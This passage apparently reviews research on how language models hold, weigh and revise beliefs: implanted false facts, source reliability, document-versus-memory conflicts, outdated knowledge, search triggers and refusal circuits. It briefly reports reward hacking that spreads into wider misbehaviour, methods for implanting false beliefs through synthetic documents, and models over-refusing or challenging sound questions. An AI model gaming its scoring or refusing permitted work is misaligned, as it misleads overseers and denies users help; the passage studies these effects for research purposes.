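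Plausible false facts were hard to correct once models had been trained on them. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Most beliefs survived, except for some egregious ones. Models that had only received the false fact in a prompt often gave it up. Letting Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, reason for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on belief, and the model reversed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. A user who asks such a model to double-check an answer may therefore get the same error with a longer justification.

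A model's activations might still contain a sign that the fact is false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for one with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the lens's output while versions of Qwen3-8B wrote about false facts. A model fine-tuned on one false fact showed almost no such signal for that fact but did show it for false facts it had not been trained on, so the fine-tuning had apparently removed the signal only for the fact it taught.

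Probes give a less complete picture of acceptance. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes for truth classified most implanted facts as true. They then trained stricter probes to separate false implanted facts from true facts, including true facts implanted in the same way. These probes still identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes could have detected the effect of those words on the model.

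Implanting facts can also damage a model's judgement of unrelated content. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on documents that mentioned invented organisations. The model became more inclined to treat other fictional things as real, an effect the researchers call reality drift. The probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and the probability for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

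Putting a fixed marker at the start of every training document roughly halved the model's belief in fictional and made-up things, but it also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach. Nutter and colleagues also reduced the drift with a method they call grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained model. In a test with five of the false claims from *Negation Neglect*, grafting avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up things, while belief in the claims themselves was only somewhat weaker, at 82 per cent compared with 93.

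An implanted belief can pass all the usual tests and still not influence what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this in training often start to behave badly in other ways too. They first trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model then defended that view when challenged. After it learned to hack, its misbehaviour score was 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A similar message in the prompt during training did prevent the misbehaviour.

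By contrast, documents that linked reward hacking to unrelated ethical views steered later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training is good at creating new associations but poor at overriding old ones. If they are right, a model may firmly assert a new claim in conversation while the older content it contradicts still shapes the model's behaviour.

### Rating a source and using the rating

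A model may know that a newspaper is unreliable without using that knowledge. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Haiti in 1984. They then told it that a named news outlet had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The claim was in the prompt, but the model had to rely on its learned content to know how trustworthy the outlet was.

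The benchmark uses 132 real outlets with reliability scores that combine several professional ratings. Source discernment is the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the model moves its answer. A value of 0 means reliability makes no difference, and 1 would mean the model always moves its answer further for a more reliable outlet. Across about 670,000 trials, 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. They moved their answers further for the more reliable of two outlets only 51 or 52 per cent of the time. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, although both effects were tiny.

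Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked the models to rate each outlet before answering again, which let them separate two possible failures:

- **Misjudging the source.** The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional scores, so the models had a moderately accurate idea of which outlets were reliable.
- **Not using the judgement.** The correlation between a model's own rating and how far it moved its answer was 0.46. Even by their own standards, the models applied their ratings only in part.

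Asking for a rating first helped, but source discernment still reached only 0.089. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and away from false ones, but no better at taking the source into account. GPT-5 was among the newest models tested, and later ones may do better. The models might also have treated the claim as hearsay, since a user was reporting what an outlet had said, but the results were similar when Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution.

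Applying a general reliability score may also be a mistake, because an accurate weather forecaster may know nothing about medicine. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two forecasters in an invented village. One had correctly predicted the river level in 18 of 20 weeks, the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, claims that one forecaster or the other had endorsed.

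All six models recalled the records fairly well and trusted new river forecasts more when they came from the better forecaster. Five also gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points on claims about natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, but at most 6 points on claims about spirits. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, hardly applied the record beyond river forecasts. It gave the better forecaster an advantage of 15.5 points on river levels, but only 3.3 points on natural causes and none on spirits.

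The low scores for spirits could reflect how unlikely the models rated those claims, whoever made them. Guan therefore repeated the test in a version of the village where spirits were taken to exist. Four of the five models that had applied the record to natural causes still gave it much less weight for spirits, but the difference disappeared in the fifth, Qwen3.5-27B. For most of the models, then, the lower weight seems to come from what they treat the forecasting record as evidence for.

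### Do ratings of news outlets rest on word associations?

Models can match expert ratings of news outlets without applying the experts' criteria. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models label 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepage text. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff check matters such as corrections policies and ownership. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two models labelled about a third of these unreliable. Reliable right-leaning sites were the most likely to be mislabelled.

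Loru and colleagues argue that the models may rely on associations between words instead of applying standards. When the models gave keywords to explain their labels, they used politicians' names and terms such as "deep state" for unreliable sites, and "local news" for reliable ones. This evidence is indirect because a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answer. A human expert might also choose similar words for the same sites.

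The models also did nearly as well without reading the homepage. Loru and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines how many of the relevant sites a model finds with how often its label is right, and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 when given only a site's address and 0.86 when it also had the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the page and 0.79 with it. Since the models could rate outlets without any text from the page, they must have learned something about them in training, which could include the published ratings themselves. A model that recalls a rating may be right about a famous outlet but have little information about a new one.

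Guan provides more direct evidence of word association. Six models rated meaningless statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from a scientist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Guan tested each model with and without a human participant's profile to imitate, which gave twelve comparisons. When the statements used New Age terms, the models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of the twelve. When Guan replaced those terms with physics terms and kept the sentences just as meaningless, the models favoured the physicist in ten. The models seem to have judged whether the vocabulary suited the speaker. However, the test used only two statements of each type, so other wording might give different results.

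The expert ratings also have limits. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studies how models that read both text and images treat eight news brands, and compares the results with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. It describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard. A model that disagrees with such a service is not necessarily wrong about the outlet.

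### Do models keep track of how much evidence they have?

Trusting a claim also means knowing how much evidence supports it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts, from its weight, which is how much new evidence it would take to change it. They studied this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. If every chance is equally likely at first, an ideal observer who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should predict heads with probability

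*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The estimated probability of heads, *p*, is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, *p* rises to 0.60 in the first case but only 0.51 in the second, so the two beliefs have the same content but different weights.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave a model some evidence, added *m* new tosses and asked for a new estimate. They then calculated

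*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*,

where *a* is how strongly the estimate still depends on the old evidence and *S* is how strongly it depends on the new tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. The old evidence counts for exactly as many tosses as it contains.

Nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, did not behave this way. When they saw 64 tosses written out one by one, the old evidence counted for 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model. When they saw the same tosses as a summary, such as "48 heads and 16 tails", it counted for 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. When a source told a model the coin's chance of heads, that information counted for 54 tosses under one question, but under another question that should have had the same answer, no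 amount of new evidence changed the model's answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recalculate how much weight to give it from the text in their context. They also changed some models' beliefs by altering the activations directly, so no text supported the new beliefs. In two models with eight billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased the change, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place.

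Learned content usually has no supporting text in the context either. If the same explanation applies to it, a model might answer "Königsberg" without a usable record of whether four biographies or a single web page supported that answer. Li and colleagues did not test facts learned in training. The persistence of implanted facts shows that learned content can be much harder to undo than an altered activation, but not that the model has a usable record of how much evidence supported those facts.

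Writing the evidence down largely solved the problem for coin tosses. When a model first wrote the number of heads and tails in its reasoning, it weighted 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether it had seen them individually or as a summary. Its answer followed the written count, even when that count was wrong.

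## How does a model decide whether what it learned applies?

A model can learn a fact correctly and still be wrong to use it. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that final learned that Argentina are the champions, which is no longer true. The model should follow a prompt that reports the final, but keep to what it learned if the prompt contains a deliberately false claim. It also has to decide whether to rely on what it learned when a question contains a false assumption, or when it could search the web before answering.

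### Learned content against a document

Researchers study whether a model relies on what it learned or on its prompt by giving it a sentence that contradicts what it learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They tested 31 open models to check a 2023 study that had covered fewer models and only one kind of fact. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the learned answer 24 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 7 per cent for company founders to 58 per cent for official languages. Some of this variation reflects missing knowledge, since several small models could not name any book's author even without the contradictory sentence.

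Larger models kept to their learned answers more often. About half the models also did so more often for countries that people write about frequently, as the 2023 study had found, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of learned answers by about 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by about 21 points in one version of the Ministral-3 models. The prompt's wording could have a much larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, the rate differed by 95 points between the question-and-answer format and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A result from one prompt is weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

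Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five larger models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books. The study estimated how firmly the models had learned each answer by counting visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. In one condition, the model saw a false sentence and then the question. In another, it answered the question first and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer.

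| Model | Sentence first, obscure subjects | Sentence first, famous subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

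When the sentence came first, fame made almost no difference except in Llama. It mattered more once a model had given its own answer, although hardly at all for Gemini. The last column shows that the learned answers were often still available. The models apparently treated the sentence as something the user wanted them to use, which is a reasonable reading of many prompts. The figures overstate the damage, because in many cases the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another. Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly.

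Learned facts that change over time may be especially hard to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradicting documents had less effect on models' answers about changeable and disputed facts than on their answers about stable ones. This is unfortunate because new documents are most likely to be right about facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but most of the questions in that study concerned facts that don't change.

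### Why no fixed rule works

To measure how a document affects an answer, researchers need to keep the question the same and change only the document. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, did this with sets of facts from Wikidata that were right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. They used questions that two models could answer correctly without help. When the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer only 8 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12 per cent. Llama declined to answer in most of the other cases and gave a wrong answer in about 20 per cent. When the models first wrote notes on what they knew, Qwen gave the right answer 67 per cent of the time and Llama 32 per cent.

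Pham Van and Tran also argue that any fixed rule for choosing between the two sources will fail in some settings. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs one point. If a share π of the documents are right, a model that always follows the document earns an average of

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1.

A model that ignores the documents and is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.2. Following the document is better only when π is above 0.6. To decide well, a model therefore needs an estimate of how often documents are right in that setting, as well as evidence about the particular conflict.

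The size of the disagreement between a document and a model's own answer cannot show which is right. AdaCAD, a method for adjusting a model's output, gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. In Pham Van and Tran's test with wrong documents, the average weight was almost the same whether Llama's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). When Llama could answer a question alone but was given a wrong document, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers from 20 to 70 per cent.

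Pham Van and Tran's system combines the model's notes, each with an estimated reliability, with a setting for how often documents are right. With Qwen, it scored 45.3 overall (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. But the researchers gave that setting its true value, which a user would normally have to guess. The system also gained nothing on questions where the model lacked the knowledge.

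### Hints from unreliable sources

A hint from an unreliable source tests whether a model gives advice the right weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, four-option exam questions. They told the models that a predictor had chosen a particular option, that its accuracy was *r*, and that when wrong, it was equally likely to pick any of the three incorrect options.

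Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the ideal response. Suppose a model initially gives option C a probability of 0.4, and a predictor with 50 per cent accuracy names C.

1. The starting odds on C are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.
2. If C is right, the predictor names it with probability 0.5. If another option is right, the predictor names C with probability 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.
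3. The hint is three times as likely if C is right, so the odds triple to 2. The new probability is 2 / 3, or about 0.67.

In general, the hint should multiply the odds by 3*r* / (1 − *r*). Guo and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds, so their benchmark is a shift of log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)). A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a random guess, so its hint should not change the odds. If the predictor is always wrong, its hint rules out C.

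The models did not respond this way. The table applies each model's average shift to the same starting probability of 0.4.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Qwen's response was about right for a very accurate predictor, but Gemma hardly used the stated accuracy at all. Both models moved strongly towards an option that the prompt had in effect ruled out, though they could treat a hint as evidence against an option when the wording was direct. Both became less likely to choose C when the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* C.

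In the main experiment, which also included a third model, the hint came from a professor, a friend or a dog. For each source, the average shift in log-odds was about the same whether the model had initially given the suggested answer a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Bayes' rule also requires a constant shift, so the models combined the hint with their earlier confidence in roughly the right way but gave the hint the wrong weight. A professor's hint moved them more than a dog's. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" slightly raised the probability of the suggested answer on average.

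Rewarding a model for agreeing with users could produce this habit. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial network on invented questions, then rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer. It began to follow even a source whose hints carried no information. This shows that such training can cause the habit, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, and larger models may respond differently.

### Outdated content

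A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the newer one, or it may have learned both and still favour the older. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for the second case in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government, chief executives and sports coaches. When the question gave no date, the models favoured the former office-holder over the successor for 53 to 54 per cent of those changes.

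Hossain and colleagues then kept only the records where the model, given a dated question such as "As of 2024, who was …", assigned the newer name a high enough probability to suggest that it had learned the name. In 4 to 10 per cent of these records, the model favoured the newer name when the question had a date and the older name when it did not. These cases made up only about 1 to 7 per cent of all records, so they explain a small part of the preference for outdated names.

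Putting a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. The share would be lower for outdated answers in general, because the researchers selected these cases partly by how the model responded to a dated question. A probe for detecting such cases without the date had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66.

Changes in medical guidance cause similar errors in larger models. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 gave the current answer to 71 per cent of questions and an outdated one to 15 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 55 and 25 per cent. Such errors are easy to miss because the question may not mention time. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. That level had become the European Union's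 limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt that its information was current.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

To judge whether a fact may have changed, a model needs some idea of the current date and of its cutoff, the date its training text ends. Pęzik and colleagues estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. They told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Accuracy dropped twice for some models, perhaps because their developers added a smaller amount of newer text late in training.

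| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Drops in accuracy | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
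| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Most of these models named a cutoff earlier than the one their developer gave. Their answers to the news questions were often a better guide. Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff months too early but declined nearly all questions about events after its last drop in accuracy. But a high refusal rate can also reflect excessive caution, and Claude declined almost half the questions about 2023 and 2024, a period it partly knew. Developers' dates aren't exact either. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

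A model may also encode more than one current year. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared the year that models named when asked with the year implied by their verb tenses. To find the second, they gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there", varied the year, and noted when "was" stopped being more likely than a present or future verb such as "is" or "will". In 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

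In one experiment, stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that models named in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tense in only 1.7 per cent. A model can therefore repeat the correct date while other parts of its output still reflect the date of its training text. The experiment measured verb tense, so it doesn't show how often this happens with facts.

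Some models have dismissed real events after their training cutoff as invented. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its November 2025 release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only up to 2024 and no internet connection, and it accused Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date once it could look up current information.

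Search results did not always remove the doubt. A user's post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning treated real news as satire or a simulation. In one, the model took the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the doubt mainly wasted computation. These examples come from one user and do not show how common the problem was.

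Some suspicion is sensible, because a claim that is absent from the training text may be false or may describe a later event. A model that accepted every surprising document would avoid Gemini's mistake but could be misled by planted falsehoods. To tell true reports from false ones, a model has to consider how much time may have passed since its training and how plausible the reported change is.

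### False premises and lookalikes

A model can also recall accurate content about the wrong person. Suppose a user asks where the physicist Anna Keller studied, and there is no physicist of that name. The model has learned about Anna Keller the chemist and about many physicists, which is enough for it to name a plausible university. It would do better to say that it knows of no such physicist and ask whether the user means the chemist.

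*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested this kind of mistake with 110 questions that had a false premise, such as that an invented thing exists. A language model built to run on people's own devices made up an answer to 69 per cent of them, while comparable small models from the Gemma and Llama families did so for about 26 and 13 per cent. The on-device model also declined less than 1 per cent of 150 ordinary questions, so its willingness to answer those did not come from telling them apart from flawed ones.

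Telling a model to look for false premises can make it reject true ones. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B received such an instruction with 120 flawed and 120 sound questions. It challenged 74 per cent of the flawed questions, but also 57 per cent of the sound ones. For example, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. The researchers also used a probe on the model's activations to choose the 35 per cent of questions that seemed most suspect, and gave the instruction only with those. The model then challenged 42 per cent of the flawed questions and 14 per cent of the sound ones. When the same number of questions was chosen at random, it challenged 26 per cent of the flawed questions and 20 per cent of the sound ones.

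These results would look worse in ordinary use, where most questions are probably sound. If 5 per cent of questions have a false premise, only about 6 per cent of the challenges would be justified when the model always receives the instruction to check, and about 14 per cent when the probe's output determines whether it does. A justified challenge can also contain a wrong correction. When always told to check, Llama gave a correction that passed an automatic check for only 47 per cent of the flawed questions.

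A false premise can appear in a routine task as well as in a factual question. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses requests such as "Discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019," although OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It concludes that such requests suppress corrections that models have the knowledge to make. Its categories of false claims include false attributions and false identities, which come closest to confusing one Anna Keller with another. In such cases, a model may recognise the mistake but treat the task as more important, much as the models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed a false sentence until the prompt included an instruction not to.

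### Deciding to search

A web search can supply what a model never learned or what has changed since training, but only if something triggers the search. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about this. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

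*Wired* attributed the errors to the models' training cutoffs. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this, because two days after the attack ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. Its developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the more likely cause is an inconsistent decision about when to search. Because searches take time and computation, companies use automatic systems to make this decision, but they do not disclose how these systems work. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which, according to CJR, led the service to use less computation on the answer.

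The model can decide whether to rely on what it learned, or developers can add a separate component that decides. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example of each. In Self-RAG (2024), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model to signal when it needed documents. In Probing-RAG (2025), Baek, Chang and colleagues used a probe on the model's activations to decide. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold directly, for instance so that the system searches more often on medical questions. A model that makes its own decision can take account of a word such as "today" in the question, but irrelevant wording may also change its decision.

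A confidence trigger can save searches, as the earlier example shows. The model knew the birthplaces of 90 out of 100 famous scientists and 20 out of 100 local politicians. Suppose searching gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the model already knows it.

| When the model searches | Searches | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 110 |
| For every question | 200 | 190 |
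| For politicians only | 100 | 185 |
| Only when its own answer is wrong | 90 | about 195 |

Searching only for politicians halves the number of searches but loses five right answers. A perfect confidence signal would do better than searching every time, because searches sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If searching gave the right answer only 85 per cent of the time, searching for everything would give 170 right answers and searching only for politicians would give 175. This is a realistic concern, since Pham Van and Tran found that their models rarely kept to a correct answer when the supplied facts were wrong.

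In this example, a familiarity cue is nearly as useful as a real signal of knowledge. But the cue would fail on a question about Venezuela's president, because Maduro is a familiar figure and a model trained before his capture would have learned one clear answer. A trigger based on low confidence could fail for the same reason. To catch outdated answers, a search trigger has to estimate how likely a fact is to have changed since training, even when the model's confidence is high.

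## What happens inside a model when it judges what it knows?

A probe may detect that a model is about to answer wrongly even if the model does not use that information. To find out which signals a model uses, researchers change its activations and observe whether its behaviour changes.

They often start with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that describes a model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Ideally it corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as basketball or an apology. If *x* is the list of activations, then

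*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the directions of two features, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how active those features are. The sparse autoencoder in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* has 32,768 features but uses only 50 for any one list of activations.

Steering means adding a direction *d* to the activations *x* while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. Patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another. If the second run then gives the first run's confidence rating, the copied activations carry information that determines the rating.

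### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model has learned about from names it has not. They asked the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

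Some features were active almost only for one group. One responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The same features worked for all four kinds of name, and the best ones were in the middle layers.

These features affect whether the model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly every time. When they altered the parameters to stop any part of the model from activating that feature's direction, it declined much less often than normal. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown.

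The steering added numbers about twice as large as the activations themselves, so it shows that the features can control refusals, but not how much they normally do. The experiment that altered parameters is better evidence of the features' normal role, because it removed a signal instead of adding an unnaturally large one. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

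Ferrando and colleagues found these features with sparse autoencoders trained on the pretrained models, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat versions. Post-training apparently connected an existing recognition signal to the new behaviour of refusing.

The same signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Transformers use components called attention heads to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2, certain heads collect facts about a person from the last token of the name, and they draw more on that token when the name is known. Strengthening the "unknown" feature weakened this transfer even for known names.

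The features had much less influence on what the model reported about its knowledge. When asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted its answers only slightly.

Another feature, in a two-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, predicted errors before the model began to answer, with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model attempted. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information, whether the model or someone else lacks it.

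### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with a user. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while familiar names activate "known answer" features that suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and Claude apologises that it has no record of such a person. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

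This arrangement fails when a model recognises a name but has not learned the fact that the user wants. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The likely sequence is:

1. Karpathy's name activates the "known answer" features, although less strongly than Michael Jordan's does.
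2. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model starts to answer.
3. The model fails to retrieve a paper by Karpathy, but it does associate the name with research on neural networks.
4. A well-known paper from that field becomes the most probable continuation.

The last two steps are inferred from the answer, but experiments support the first two. Weakening the "known answer" features enough made Claude decline the question about Karpathy. Claude normally declined the same question about a less famous researcher, but strengthening those features made it invent a paper. Familiar words in a question misled people in a similar way in Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments.

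These features are only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make Claude decline to name Michael Jordan's sport, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have a clear effect.

### Models that answer by default

Some models try to answer questions by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 784 factual questions. The model answered 402 incorrectly and declined to answer only 147, all about events after its training cutoff.

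The refusals had a recognisable set of features, which the study calls a register. These features represent apologies, polite hedges and official-sounding language, and one produces the word "As", which begins the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The study found no comparable marker of confabulation, its term for a confident wrong answer that the model does not recognise as wrong. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic, phrasing and format of the answer. A marker could still exist, because the sparse autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, which were taken from a single layer before the answer began.

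Steering towards refusal mostly changed how a reply began. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, strong steering made 97 per cent of replies open with the usual refusal words, but only 30 per cent ended as refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without steering, had about the same result. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left 93 per cent of correct answers correct. Steering therefore affects whether the model attempts an answer, but not whether it has learned the fact.

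Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. The difference may come from post-training. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Llama's activations also contained more information than Qwen's about whether an answer was correct. On two other sets of questions, Llama's activations predicted correctness 21 to 25 percentage points better than the wording of the question did, compared with 4 to 10 points for Qwen's. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

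### When does verbal confidence form?

After answering a question, a model may already have a confidence rating stored in its activations, or it may work one out only when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with trivia questions and the model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon.

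In a transformer, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the line break contain no information about the request that follows. If changing them changes the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate its answer before the request.

The researchers ran four experiments on the activations at the line break and at the final colon:

| Experiment | Change to the activations | Result at the line break | Result at the final colon |
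|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a direction for high or low confidence | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 21–25 | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Scramble the answer, then restore the original activations at one token | Rating partly recovers, most at layer 25 | Rating almost fully recovers, after layer 30 |
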